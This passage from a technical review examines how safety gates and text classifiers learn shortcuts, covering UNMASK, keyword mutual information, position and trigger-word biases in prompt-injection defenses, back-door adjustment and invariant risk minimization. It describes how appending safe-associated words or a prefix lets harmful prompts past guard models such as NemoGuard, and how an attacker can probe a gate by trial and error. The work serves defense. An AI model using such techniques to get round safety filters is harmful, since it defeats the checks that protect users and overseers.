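4. The next screen looks at texts that contain the pattern but have a different label. A pattern passes if the classifier wrongly predicts the associated label more often on these texts than on texts without the pattern.
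5. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the label. The code from step 1 confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without knowing what it should be. GPT-4o tries again if either check fails.
6. For each accepted pair, the program subtracts the classifier's probability for the associated label before the edit from its probability after. The pattern counts as a shortcut in use if the average drop exceeds 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

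Results on natural language inference illustrate why the last two steps are needed. In this task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same data. Of the ten patterns most closely tied to the labels, BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six.

The pattern that failed the test on both models pairs "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It had the strongest association with its label, with an odds ratio of 10. A model may still rely on it despite the failed test, because removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing some confirmed patterns did, and the test had only 27 pairs.

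### What UNMASK found in toxic comments

The dataset closest to a safety gate's work is CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not. GPT-4o proposed 1,695 patterns, and 223 remained after the checks for faulty code and duplicates. The ten best all passed the paired test on both models. The table gives the average change in the probability of "toxic" for six of them, in percentage points.

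| Pattern removed | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | −52.1 | −51.0 |
| Words for sexual orientation | −49.4 | −47.6 |
| Religious words | −43.0 | −42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 |
| Interjections | −24.3 | −28.4 |

These figures are upper bounds because GPT-4o removed all of a comment's patterns together. The drop for "you", for example, may include the effect of an insult in the same comment. A stricter test removed one pattern and kept the others. Nine of the ten patterns still passed on BERT, but interjections did not (p = 0.068).

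The insults are a doubtful example of a shortcut. Under most policies, calling someone an idiot is part of what makes a comment toxic, so a classifier should react to it. Group names are a much clearer example, since mentioning a religion is not toxic.

A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits, half from CivilComments and half from the inference task. The edits kept the label unchanged in 94 cases and removed the pattern in 98. For CivilComments, 49 of 50 labels were unchanged. This is reassuring about the edits overall, but the check covered only five edits per pattern and used one reviewer. A yes-or-no label also misses differences of degree. If an edit makes a vicious comment merely rude, the comment may still count as toxic, but the classifier's toxicity probability should fall somewhat.

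Ravuru and Srivastava also used the patterns to repair the model. They divided the training comments into groups by pattern and label, took the same number of comments from each group, and retrained only BERT's last layer on them. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight demographic groups. The lowest of these 16 accuracies rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

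Another repair gives less weight to examples that the patterns alone can classify. With UNMASK's patterns instead of patterns from simpler searches, this repair produced a classifier that wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments about each of the eight groups but missed more toxic ones. Neither experiment tested resistance to attackers.

### Keywords tied to a label

UNMASK relies on a language model to think of candidates. For single words, counting is enough. Tasawong and colleagues, who found that WildGuard's safe training prompts tend to be questions, ranked words by local mutual information (LMI):

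LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) ).

Here p(w, y) is how often word w occurs with label y, p(y | w) is the share of the word's occurrences that have that label, and p(y) is the label's overall share. The logarithm is positive when the label is more common with the word than it is overall. Multiplying by p(w, y) gives common words more weight.

Suppose the training prompts contain a million words, half of them in safe prompts. "How" occurs 10,000 times, 8,000 of them in safe prompts, so its LMI for the safe label is 0.008 × ln(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.0038. A word that occurs only ten times, always in safe prompts, has an LMI of 0.00001 × ln(1 / 0.5), or about 0.000007. The rare word is the better predictor when it appears, but "how" affects far more prompts. Ranking words by LMI therefore tends to miss rare trigger words, including ones an attacker might find useful.

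LMI describes the training data, so Tasawong and colleagues also tested whether gates use the words. They combined random selections of the 100 words with the highest LMI for the harmful label into texts such as "controversial target from against:", which contain no request. WildGuard and NemoGuard generally blocked more of these texts as the number of words grew, which did not happen with texts made of random words. Users don't write strings like these, so the result may not apply to ordinary prompts.

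In a second test, Tasawong and colleagues kept 683 real harmful prompts intact and added up to 100 words associated with the safe label to the end of each. The prompts remained just as harmful, but NemoGuard let 135 (20%) through. Its recall on the same benchmark implies it would have missed about 40 without the added words. WildGuard let 20 (3%) through. The words came from a fixed list, so the test did not involve an adaptive attacker.

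WildGuard does not rely on keywords alone. It caught 91.5% of the harmful prompts in the XSTest benchmark, even though 36% of the words in those prompts are associated with the safe label and 14% with the harmful one, much like the safe prompts in WildGuard's training data.

### Position, trigger words and topic

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests for three other shortcuts. It mainly studies versions of Llama-3 and Mistral fine-tuned with StruQ and SecAlign to resist injected instructions, rather than separate gates. In attack data, the injected instruction usually comes late in the prompt, so a model might learn to treat whatever comes last as an attack.

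To test for this position bias, Li and colleagues put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt and counted how often the model failed to give a recognizable answer to each. The table has the results for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

| Model | Fine-tuning | No answer to first question | No answer to second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
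| Llama-3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The Llama-3 figures are hard to interpret because the second question differs from the first in role as well as position. The prompt template puts it in a separate field marked "input". StruQ trains models to prioritize the instruction field over the data field, so a model that ignores the second question may be doing what its developers wanted. The Mistral template puts both questions in the same user message, which makes the Mistral results better evidence of position bias. When a prompt contained five questions, the StruQ version of Mistral answered the second and later questions far less often than the first, while the original model kept answering. A stricter design would ask each pair of questions in both orders, so that every question served as its own control.

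The test for trigger words also included five separate gates that detect prompt injection. Li and colleagues ran them on nearly 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts and on 113 harmless prompts from a test set called NotInject, each containing three words common in attacks. LakeraGuard flagged 9.1% of the ordinary prompts and 58.5% of those with trigger words. The two sets contain different prompts, so the 49-point difference isn't a paired result. Li and colleagues also ran a much better test by deleting the trigger words from the 113 prompts.

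| Gate | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged after deletion | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9% | 23.8% | −30.1 |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% | −10.8 |
| PromptGuard2 | 11.5% | 1.7% | −9.8 |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% | −8.0 |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% | −0.9 |

For LakeraGuard, the words account for about 11 points, and something else about these prompts must explain the rest. Deepset flags nearly everything with or without them. The paper's headline figure is that one trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%, but this comes from the unpaired comparison and from prompts with three trigger words. Li and colleagues say that inserting harmless technical words as a control had no such effect, but they give no figures.

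The evidence for the third shortcut, topic bias, is weaker still. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model fine-tuned on text about instructions and security might do worse on unfamiliar subjects. They measured average accuracy on three sets of exam questions, and the largest drop was from 31.6% to 12.8%, for Llama-3 with StruQ. However, they did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. They also say they asked the questions one at a time, but three of their four averages for fine-tuned models match those from the two-question position test, so the lower accuracy may be mostly due to the position effect.

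Topic is hard to test with paired edits because changing a prompt's topic changes most of its words, and often what the user is asking for.

### How paired edits mislead

Deleting a word from a harmful request can remove the harm. If a gate scores "how do I build a bomb" high and "how do I build a" low, both scores are correct. Smaller changes in meaning are easier to miss. Some of UNMASK's edits changed "never" to "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into a mere difference.

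Deleting words can also add a new clue. *The Illusion of Intent* removed telltale words from the texts given to linear safety probes, and the probes' AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. Random guessing would give 0.5, so the deletion must have reversed the ranking. The probes clearly depended on the wording, but part of the drop comes from how the edit changed the texts.

When a text contains several shortcuts, testing them one at a time can badly underestimate their combined effect. Imagine a logistic regression that starts at −4, adds 6 for each of two trigger words, and converts the sum into a probability. With both words, the sum is 8 and the probability is above 0.99. Removing either word leaves a sum of 2 and a probability of 0.88, but removing both lowers the probability to 0.02. Comparing sums instead of probabilities solves the problem here, since each word always contributes 6. In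 a large neural network, the effects may not add up this way, so developers also have to test combinations.

Such redundancy may help explain another of Ravuru and Srivastava's results. They removed words such as "terrible" and "excellent" from film reviews while keeping the opinion the same, and BERT's probabilities changed by less than one point on average. They conclude that BERT does not exploit these words as shortcuts. But BERT may still use them, since a long review usually contains plenty of other evidence of the reviewer's opinion.

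Finally, a paired edit can only test a feature that someone has proposed. The code in UNMASK can count words or measure length but cannot recognize tone or topic, and its search missed even some simple words. The CivilComments dataset marks mentions of eight demographic groups. Without seeing those marks, UNMASK found six of the groups but missed "male" and "female". A simpler search, which ranked single words by their association with the label, found only insults and none of the eight groups.

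Developers can find candidate shortcuts by looking inside the model, without having to guess them first. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names as shortcuts in film reviews and identified attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words, that pushed the model towards a verdict before it had processed the whole review. Tracing those early verdicts back to individual words identified the shortcuts. A developer could trace a gate's false alarms in the same way, then check each suspicious word with a paired edit.

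## Adjusting for a confounder recorded in the training data

A developer who merges several datasets usually knows which dataset each training example came from. This record can help correct a gate that has learned to rely on differences between the datasets, even though later prompts won't have a source label. Adjusting for a confounder like this comes from the social sciences, where researchers often have to separate the effects of correlated variables.

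### Omitted-variable bias

Let x be a text feature such as a formatting mark, z the source and y the label. Suppose the label depends linearly on the mark and the source, and the mark and the source are themselves correlated:

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z + ε

z = δ₀ + δ₁x + τ

Here ε and τ are random errors. Leaving z out of the model amounts to substituting the second line into the first, which gives

y = (β₀ + β₂δ₀) + (β₁ + β₂δ₁)x + (ε + β₂τ).

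The weight on the mark is now β₁ + β₂δ₁ instead of β₁, and the extra term β₂δ₁ is the omitted-variable bias. It is the product of how strongly the source predicts the label (β₂) and how strongly the mark is associated with the source (δ₁), so it is zero if either is zero. *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2018) uses this derivation to explain why text classifiers need adjustment for confounders.

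The earlier example of an attack collection (A) and a set of chat logs (B) shows the size of the bias. Each source now has 1,000 prompts.

| Source | Formatting mark | Prompts | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 800 | 720 |
| A | no | 200 | 180 |
| B | yes | 100 | 10 |
| B | no | 900 | 90 |

Within each source, the mark has no effect (β₁ = 0), but 90% of prompts from A are harmful, compared with 10% of those from B (β₂ = 0.8). Of the 900 marked prompts, 88.9% come from A, compared with 18.2% of the 1,100 unmarked ones, so δ₁ = 0.707. The bias is 0.8 × 0.707 = 0.566, which accounts for the whole gap in the pooled data between marked prompts (81.1% harmful) and unmarked ones (24.5% harmful).

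A gate that blocked every marked prompt would catch 730 of the 1,000 harmful prompts and wrongly block 170 of the 1,000 harmless ones. Suppose that, in use, 10% of prompts like those in A are harmful and 90% of prompts like those in B are harmful. The same gate would then catch 170 harmful prompts and wrongly block 730 harmless ones. Landeiro and Culotta call such a change in p(y|z) between training and use a confounding shift.

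### Back-door adjustment

Back-door adjustment estimates the chance of harm within each source and then averages over the sources:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) p(z).

Ordinary training in effect weights the sources by p(z|x), their shares among prompts with the same features. For a marked prompt, this gives 0.9 × 0.889 + 0.1 × 0.111 = 0.811. The adjustment uses each source's share of the whole dataset, which is one half here, so a marked prompt gets 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. An unmarked prompt also gets 0.5, so the mark no longer affects the result.

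The name comes from the causal graph, where a path leads from the formatting back to the source and from there to the label. Holding the source fixed blocks this path. The formula gives the probability of y after an intervention on x, but Landeiro and Culotta do not interpret their classifiers causally, since it would be strange to say that using a word causes a label. They use the formula to get predictions that stay accurate when p(y|z) changes.

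The gate in this example would be useless, estimating 50% for every prompt, because the mark is its only feature. The adjustment keeps any feature that separates harmful from harmless prompts within the sources. For example, if requests for working malware are always harmful in both sources, their adjusted estimate is 100%. Deleting the directions that identify a source can also remove useful content, and it lowered accuracy in Fomin's experiments.

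Averaging over sources helps less when the sources follow different labelling policies. If source A's annotators marked every insult as harmful and source B's marked none, the adjusted estimate for an insult is 50%, which matches neither policy. The developer then has to relabel the data.

### The procedure for text

With thousands of words, nobody can fill in a table like the one above for every combination. In 2016, Landeiro and Culotta, in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, showed how to get the same effect from an ordinary logistic regression. For two sources, the developer

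1. appends two features to each training text, setting the first to v and the second to 0 if the text comes from A, and the reverse if it comes from B,
2. fits the regression with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights,
3. computes each source's share of the training data, and
4. scores a new text once as if it came from A and once as if it came from B, then averages the two probabilities using those shares.

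Suppose the words of a new prompt add 0.5 to the regression's sum, while the source features add 2.2 for A and −2.2 for B. The probability of harm is then 0.94 if the prompt comes from A and 0.15 if it comes from B. If the two sources have equal shares, the gate averages these probabilities and gives the prompt a score of 0.55, regardless of its actual source.

Because of the penalty, two extra features can change the weights of thousands of words. Once a highly predictive feature accounts for a label, the regression tends not to give large weights to others that carry the same information. This is normally a problem, as in Landeiro and Culotta's example of a self-driving system that relied on a ditch beside the road during training and did poorly on roads without one. Here the source features are included deliberately, so that the regression relies on them instead of on words that carry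 the same information. The averaging in step 4 then removes the source features' influence on the verdict.

The value v controls the strength of this effect. To add 2.2 to the sum, a source feature with v = 1 needs a weight of 2.2, which adds 2.2² = 4.84 to the penalty. With v = 10, it needs a weight of only 0.22, which adds 0.048. A larger v therefore moves more of the association from the words to the source features. In one test with a large confounding shift, accuracy was low for v below 0.1, then rose by 15 points and levelled off at about v = 10.

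A developer can choose v without knowing what shift to expect. The 2018 paper draws samples from the training data, varying how strongly the confounder is related to the label, then trains on one sample and tests on another. It picks the v that best balances a high average F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) with a small spread in F1 across the samples.

### When the sources do not overlap

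Now suppose every prompt in A is harmful and every prompt in B is harmless. For any text x, the estimate is 1 within A and 0 within B, so the adjusted estimate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A request for malware and a question about roses both get 50%. Neither source contains both harmful and harmless prompts to compare, so we can't tell from the data whether the wording or the source accounts for the label. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap. Collecting more prompts from the same two sources would not help.

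The software doesn't warn about this. A penalized regression splits the weight between the words and the source features, so its scores will differ from prompt to prompt and may look reasonable. But the split depends on the penalty and on v, not on any comparison within a source. As v grows, the weights on the words shrink towards zero.

This lack of overlap is common in data for gates. In Fomin's benchmark of prompt attacks, 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one label. A developer could restore overlap by merging datasets into broader sources, for example by treating harmless office emails and email attacks as a single "emails" source. But the adjustment would then leave any differences between the two email collections uncorrected. It is better to collect examples with the missing label in each source's style.

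Landeiro and Culotta studied a real case of this in the Canadian parliament. They predicted members' parties from their speeches, and the confounder was whether a member belonged to the governing party. In the older parliament, every Liberal was in the governing party and every Conservative was in opposition, so party and confounder matched perfectly. In the newer parliament, the Conservatives governed and the Liberals were in opposition.

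They trained on the older parliament and gradually added members from the newer one. With five new members, subsampling the training data so that all four combinations of party and role were equally common beat the other methods, including adjustment, by 5 to 15 points, even though it discarded nearly all the old data. Adjustment overtook it once there were 58 new members. A modest number of examples that break the pattern may therefore be enough to make adjustment worthwhile.

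### Results when the association changes

The largest gains came in an experiment where Landeiro and Culotta predicted whether each of 6,000 Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. They could select users so that most New Yorkers were men in the training data and women in the test data, or the reverse, without changing any labels.

As the mismatch grew, the accuracy of ordinary logistic regression fell from 85% to 60%. In one setting, adjustment with v = 10 raised accuracy from 60% to 81%. When the relationship between gender and city did not change, adjustment lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points.

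The method achieved this by shrinking the weights of words associated with gender, such as "makeup" and "bestie", nearly to zero, while "brooklyn" and "dodgers" kept most of their weight. It also corrected the weights of some words that were associated with one city in the pooled data but with the other city among men and among women considered separately.

The gains were smaller on film reviews, with horror as the confounder, because only about 18% of the films were horror. Across both datasets, adjustment did better than ordinary regression at 19 levels of mismatch, worse at 8 and about the same at 5. It did worse mostly where training and test data were similar. A developer who expects little change in the relationship between source and label may reasonably decide not to adjust.

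These mismatches were artificial, but Landeiro and Culotta (2018) also studied one that arose naturally. They trained classifiers on tweets by members of the US Congress from late 2013 to predict their party, with the topic (healthcare or not) as the confounder, and tested them on tweets from January 2014 to August 2016. Ordinary regression had an F1 of 0.785 where the correlation between topic and party had not changed, but 0.64 where it had changed most, by 0.4. Adjustment scored about 8 points higher than ordinary regression at the largest change and about the same where there was none.

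### Errors in the record, and the wrong confounder

Adjustment depends on an accurate record of the confounder. Suppose that in the two-source example, 20% of the prompts from each source are recorded as coming from the other. Among prompts recorded as A, 88% of those with the mark and 48% of those without it are harmful. Among prompts recorded as B, the figures are 63% and 14%. The mark seems to predict harm within each source because it is evidence of which records are wrong. The adjusted estimates become 75% with the mark and 31% without it, not far from the unadjusted 81% and 25%.

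Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, found a similar weakness on Twitter data. With accurate records of gender, adjustment raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.85. F1 fell as they replaced more of the records with wrong ones, and at 20% errors its standard deviation had risen from 0.028 to 0.062. Random errors weaken the recorded confounder's correlation with the label, so the classifier gives too little weight to the confounder's features and too much to the words.

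They propose two repairs for cases where a second classifier has to guess the confounder. The simpler one drops training examples whose guess is uncertain, which also throws away useful data. The other first estimates the true correlation r between confounder and label from the observed correlation r′:

r = r′ √(1 + Vₑ/V_z),

where Vₑ is the variance of the errors in the guesses and V_z the variance of the confounder. It then changes the guesses to bring their correlation with the label close to r, while keeping them as plausible as possible. In some settings this worked about as well as having the true values.

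Gate developers may need such repairs because some prompts, including some in Fomin's benchmark, appear in several datasets and so have no single correct source.

Adjusting for a variable that does not need it, called over-adjustment, can also make predictions worse. Landeiro and Culotta predicted whether Yelp reviews were positive while adjusting for two variables at once, the type of business and the reviewer's gender. Adjusting for the type of business improved F1 by up to 20% over ordinary regression, but adjusting for gender made the result slightly worse when the relationship between gender and rating changed.

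The formula for omitted-variable bias explains why. Men and women wrote very similar reviews (a classifier trained to tell them apart reached an F1 of only 0.64), so δ₁ was close to zero and there was hardly any bias to remove. The gender feature was still correlated with the rating in the training data, so the regression gave it weight that did not help on new reviews. A developer can check for this by testing whether a classifier can predict the proposed confounder from the text.

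A more serious mistake is to adjust for something the text influences, such as whether the protected model refused the prompt. Harmful requests cause refusals, so comparing prompts only within the refused group or within the answered group hides much of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The back-door criterion excludes any variable the text influences.

### Clinical notes and hate speech

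Research on data source as a confounder comes mainly from medicine, where hospitals pool their records. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, call the problem confounding by provenance. They trained classifiers to find mentions of drug abuse in notes from two institutions. Such mentions appeared in 41.1% of the notes from one institution and 19.8% of those from the other, probably because of how researchers had selected the notes rather than a difference between the patients. Collections of attacks and of ordinary chats differ for much the same reason.

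Ding and colleagues trained on data with rates of 50% and 20%, then varied the rates in the test data. They measured AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision over all levels of recall. When cases became relatively more common at the institution that had few in training, adjustment improved AUPRC by 0.02 to 0.04 for classifiers that used individual words. When the original imbalance grew instead, adjustment lowered AUPRC by 0.01 to 0.02, since a shortcut is useful as long as the association behind it holds or gets stronger.

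They also tried sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network uses to encode a text's meaning. Adjustment improved performance by 0.04 to 0.06 at the largest shift, but performance still fell more steeply than it did with words. One possible reason is that a word like "makeup" has its own weight, which the regression can shrink, while an embedding mixes traces of the source with the meaning. This matters for gates because most of them use neural representations.

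*Building Robust Text Classification Models under Provenance Shift* (Ding, 2024) includes the test closest to a gate's work, which is classifying hate speech from two sources. The first is a set of 41,144 texts that annotators wrote for research, 46% of them hateful. The second is 10,703 sentences from a white supremacist forum, about 11% of them hateful. Ding trained classifiers on samples in which hate was five times as common in one source as in the other, then tested them with the ratio either reversed or unchanged.

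The table shows AUPRC before and after each correction. Each cell has two results, one for each choice of which source has more hate in the training data.

| Classifier and correction | Ratio reversed | Ratio unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Words, back-door adjustment (first comparison) | 0.51 to 0.44; 0.54 to 0.46 | |
| Words, back-door adjustment (second comparison) | 0.54 to 0.63; 0.58 to 0.67 | 0.75 to 0.65; 0.80 to 0.74 |
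| Sentence embeddings, back-door adjustment | 0.63 to 0.71; 0.73 to 0.81 | 0.83 to 0.78; 0.82 to 0.74 |
| Llama-2, subtraction of source weights | 0.76 to 0.86; 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.89 to 0.69; 0.92 to 0.62 |

The first two rows conflict. Under a reversal, adjustment made the word-based classifier worse in one comparison and better by about as much in the other. The results for sentence embeddings favour adjustment, but this conflict within the same dissertation makes it hard to be confident. It is clearer that adjustment reduces performance when nothing changes. The drop is 0.05 to 0.10, which is larger than in the 2023 clinical experiments.

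The last row shows a different method. Ding trained a copy of the language model Llama-2 to recognize the source, then subtracted a multiple of the resulting weight changes from the hate speech classifier. The corrected model does better when the ratio is reversed than when it is unchanged, which suggests that the subtraction went too far and the model now treats signs of a source as evidence for the opposite label. Ding chose the multiple that gave the best result under reversal, but a multiple estimated from the other datasets also reached 0.86 for both training samples.

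Removing the correlation between source and label from the training data is simpler and may be good enough. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) provides software for comparing 19 training methods, including back-door adjustment, on clinical notes, hate speech and other text, and reports that removing the correlation remains a strong baseline. In the two-source example, a developer could remove it by keeping 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from each source. The mark would no longer predict harm, but 1,600 of the 2,000 prompts would go unused. If each source had only one label, no prompts would be left.

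Tan and colleagues study changes in how sources relate to labels, with the same sources in training and in use. Success on this problem does not show that a classifier can handle a source it has never seen, which developers can test by leaving a whole dataset out of training. None of the datasets used by Tan and colleagues, Ding, or Landeiro and Culotta include prompts to a language model. The evidence for using back-door adjustment on a gate is therefore indirect. A developer who tries it should measure false alarms separately and reset the threshold, because averaging over sources changes the scores.

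### Why a prefix can still get through

With accurate records, back-door adjustment stops an attacker from lowering the estimate for a harmful prompt by removing its formatting mark. In the two-source example, removing the mark lowers the unadjusted estimate from 81% to 25% but doesn't change the adjusted one.

But the adjustment averages over a variable that the developer recorded, while the attacker chooses the text. If the attacker puts a prefix p before a request x, the gate computes

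Σ_z p(y | p + x, z) p(z).

The prefix is part of the text in every term, so averaging over the sources does not cancel its effect. Any word that predicts a harmless label within the sources keeps its negative weight. For instance, if harmless prompts in both A and B tend to be polite questions, politeness remains a shortcut because it does not differ between the sources.

In the earlier regression, the source features add 2.2 or −2.2. A harmful request whose words add 3 gets a score of 0.84. If an attacker prepends a sentence whose words add −6 in total, the score falls to 0.16, although the request is the same and the source features work as intended.

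Ding's framework also assumes that the wording of texts from each source stays the same between training and use, and that only the share of positive labels changes. An attacker changes the wording, and may use strings unlike anything in either source, so the estimates within A and B are both guesses for those strings. An attacker who can query the gate can find useful words by trial and error, without knowing which sources the developer used.

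## Training for a rule that holds in every environment

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares the sources of training data instead of averaging over them. A feature that predicts harm strongly in one source and weakly in another is probably a shortcut, and IRM trains the gate to ignore it. IRM was not among the seven repairs that failed to close Fomin's gap on held-out datasets, so those failures don't show whether IRM works.

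### The objective

IRM calls each source, or any other subset of the data in which shortcuts may be stronger or weaker, an environment. It divides the gate into a representation Φ, which turns a text into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a score. Let Rᵉ(w∘Φ) be the gate's average loss in environment e. IRM looks for the Φ and w that minimize

Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w ∈ argmin_v Rᵉ(v∘Φ) for every training environment e.

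The sum is much the same as in ordinary training (ERM), but the condition after "subject to" is new. It requires that, with the features fixed, retraining the classifier on any single environment would not improve on w in that environment.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives an equivalent condition for the usual losses. Among texts with the same features, the harmful share must be the same in every environment.

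### A worked example

Suppose a gate uses two features, each coded +1 when it indicates harm and −1 when it doesn't. One is a shortcut, whether the prompt follows a numbered template. The other is a content feature, an imperfect detector of requests for usable help with a harmful act. Half the prompts in each environment are harmful, and the two features' errors are independent.

For a logistic regression with one such feature, the best weight is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often the feature is right.

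| Feature | Right in environment 1 | Best weight | Right in environment 2 | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 90% | 2.20 | 80% | 1.39 |
| Content | 75% | 1.10 | 75% | 1.10 |

Only the content feature has the same best weight in both environments, so only the content feature passes.

ERM pools the environments, where the shortcut is right 85% of the time, and gives the shortcut a weight of 1.73 and the content feature a weight of 1.10. The shortcut outweighs the content feature whenever they disagree, so the gate's verdict always follows the shortcut. The gate is therefore right on 85% of the training data, but if the shortcut reverses in use and is right only 10% of the time, so is the gate. A gate that uses only the content feature is right 75% of the time in every training environment and after the reversal, so it is 10 points less accurate in training but avoids the drop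 to 10%.

### The gradient penalty

Solving the IRM problem exactly is impractical because checking each candidate representation means training a separate classifier in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler version, IRMv1, which minimizes

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here Φ produces the score before it is converted into a probability, and w is a single number that multiplies every score and stays fixed during training. The gradient measures how fast the loss in environment e would change if all the scores were scaled slightly up or down. A gradient of zero means the scores already have the best scale for that environment. The weight λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes a nonzero gradient, and with λ = 0 IRMv1 is the same as ERM.

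In the example, a gate with a single feature of weight a has the gradient a(σ(a) − p), where σ converts a score into a probability. A shortcut-only gate with a weight of 1.73 gives a probability of 0.85. Its gradient is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087 in environment 1 and +0.087 in environment 2, so the squared gradients add up to 0.015. The content-only gate has a gradient of 1.10 × (0.75 − 0.75) = 0 in both environments.

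The shortcut gate has a lower total loss, 0.85 compared with 1.12. With λ = 1, the penalty adds only 0.015 and the shortcut gate still wins. With λ = 100 it adds 1.5, and the content gate wins easily. (A gate that uses mostly content and a little of the shortcut does slightly better than either, but the shortcut's weight approaches zero as λ grows.)

A very large λ can rule out every useful gate. In real samples, even a good feature is right slightly more often in one environment than in another, so no useful gate satisfies the condition exactly. Kamath and colleagues changed the proportions in a similar example by at most half a percentage point, and the strict version of IRMv1 then gave every input the same score. They know of no principled way to choose λ.

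### An early test on toxic comments

*Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020) tested IRMv1 on CivilComments, the collection of news-site comments that UNMASK also used. About 28% of comments about Black people are labelled toxic, compared with about 11% of all comments, so a classifier may learn to treat any mention of the group as a sign of toxicity.

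In each of the two training environments and the test environment, half the comments were toxic and half were about a given group. Whether a comment was about the group matched whether it was labeled toxic for 80% of comments in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. One logistic regression on sentence embeddings was trained with ERM and another with IRM.

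| Group | ERM, training environments | IRM, training environments | ERM, reversed | IRM, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| NeuroDiverse | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM improved accuracy under reversal for three of the four groups, but not for "NeuroDiverse", which covers mental illness and intellectual disability. Even the best result is far below the 80% that Adragna and colleagues estimate for a classifier unaffected by the shortcut.

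They also checked that IRM's gain came from relying less on which group a comment was about. When they gave the classifiers an explicit feature stating whether a comment was about Black people, ERM's accuracy under reversal fell from 48.2% to 38.8%, while IRM's fell only from 58.1% to 56.0%.

These gains are probably overstated, because Adragna and colleagues chose the settings for both methods partly based on accuracy on the reversed test data. A developer would not have that data before the shift happened.

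### An invariant feature that is not causal

Adragna and colleagues then asked what IRM was using instead of the group. They represented each comment as either the sum or the average of its word vectors. The two point in the same direction, but the sum tends to be larger for longer comments, while the average lacks this information about length.

With sums, IRM reached 62.3% under reversal. With averages, it scored 50%, no better than guessing, both in the training environments and under reversal. ERM with averages scored 85.1% in training and 12.0% under reversal, so it was relying almost entirely on the group. IRM had most likely been using comment length. This experiment used different embeddings from the main one, so it is indirect evidence about the classifiers in the table.

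Length doesn't make a comment toxic, but IRM allowed it as a feature because its relationship to toxicity was about the same in both environments, which is all that IRM requires. Adragna and colleagues expect length to predict toxicity less well on Twitter, which limits how long a comment can be. Length would be an especially poor feature for a gate because anyone can make a prompt longer.

### Which shortcuts IRM removes

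Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) asked in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* whether IRM's success depends on how a shortcut arises. They used three tasks: predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, which of four topics a news article covered, and whether a film plot was a thriller or a romance. For both ERM and IRMv1, they trained a single linear layer on top of a fixed language model, DistilBERT, so only the objective differed.

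They created shortcuts in three ways:

- **The label produces the shortcut.** They inserted a neutral word, such as "pine" for one genre and "ash" for the other, before common words like "the" and "of". The inserted word matched the label in 70% of texts in one environment and 90% in the other. They also made 20% of the training labels wrong, so that the real content was less reliable.
- **A confounder affects both.** A hidden variable influenced the label and also determined the inserted word, with errors in 1% of texts in one environment and 10% in the other.
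- **Selection creates the association.** They inserted nothing, but kept mostly texts in which an existing property matched the label, such as long descriptions of romances and short ones of thrillers. The matching share was again 70% or 90%.

In the test data they reversed each shortcut completely. The table gives accuracy on that data, with ERM first and IRM second.

| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
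|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Confounder | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine cases. On data like the training data it did worse in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

The confounder row is less certain than it looks. Grunenwald and colleagues also report a search over four values of λ, using two strengths of each shortcut and several rates of wrong labels. ERM beat IRM in every confounding comparison in that search, although they write that IRM consistently won. With correct labels on news topics, for example, ERM scored 87.5% and IRM with λ = 100 scored 82.9%. They don't explain the discrepancy. They also chose λ = 100 because it did well on the reversed data, so the whole table has the same weakness as the 2020 results.

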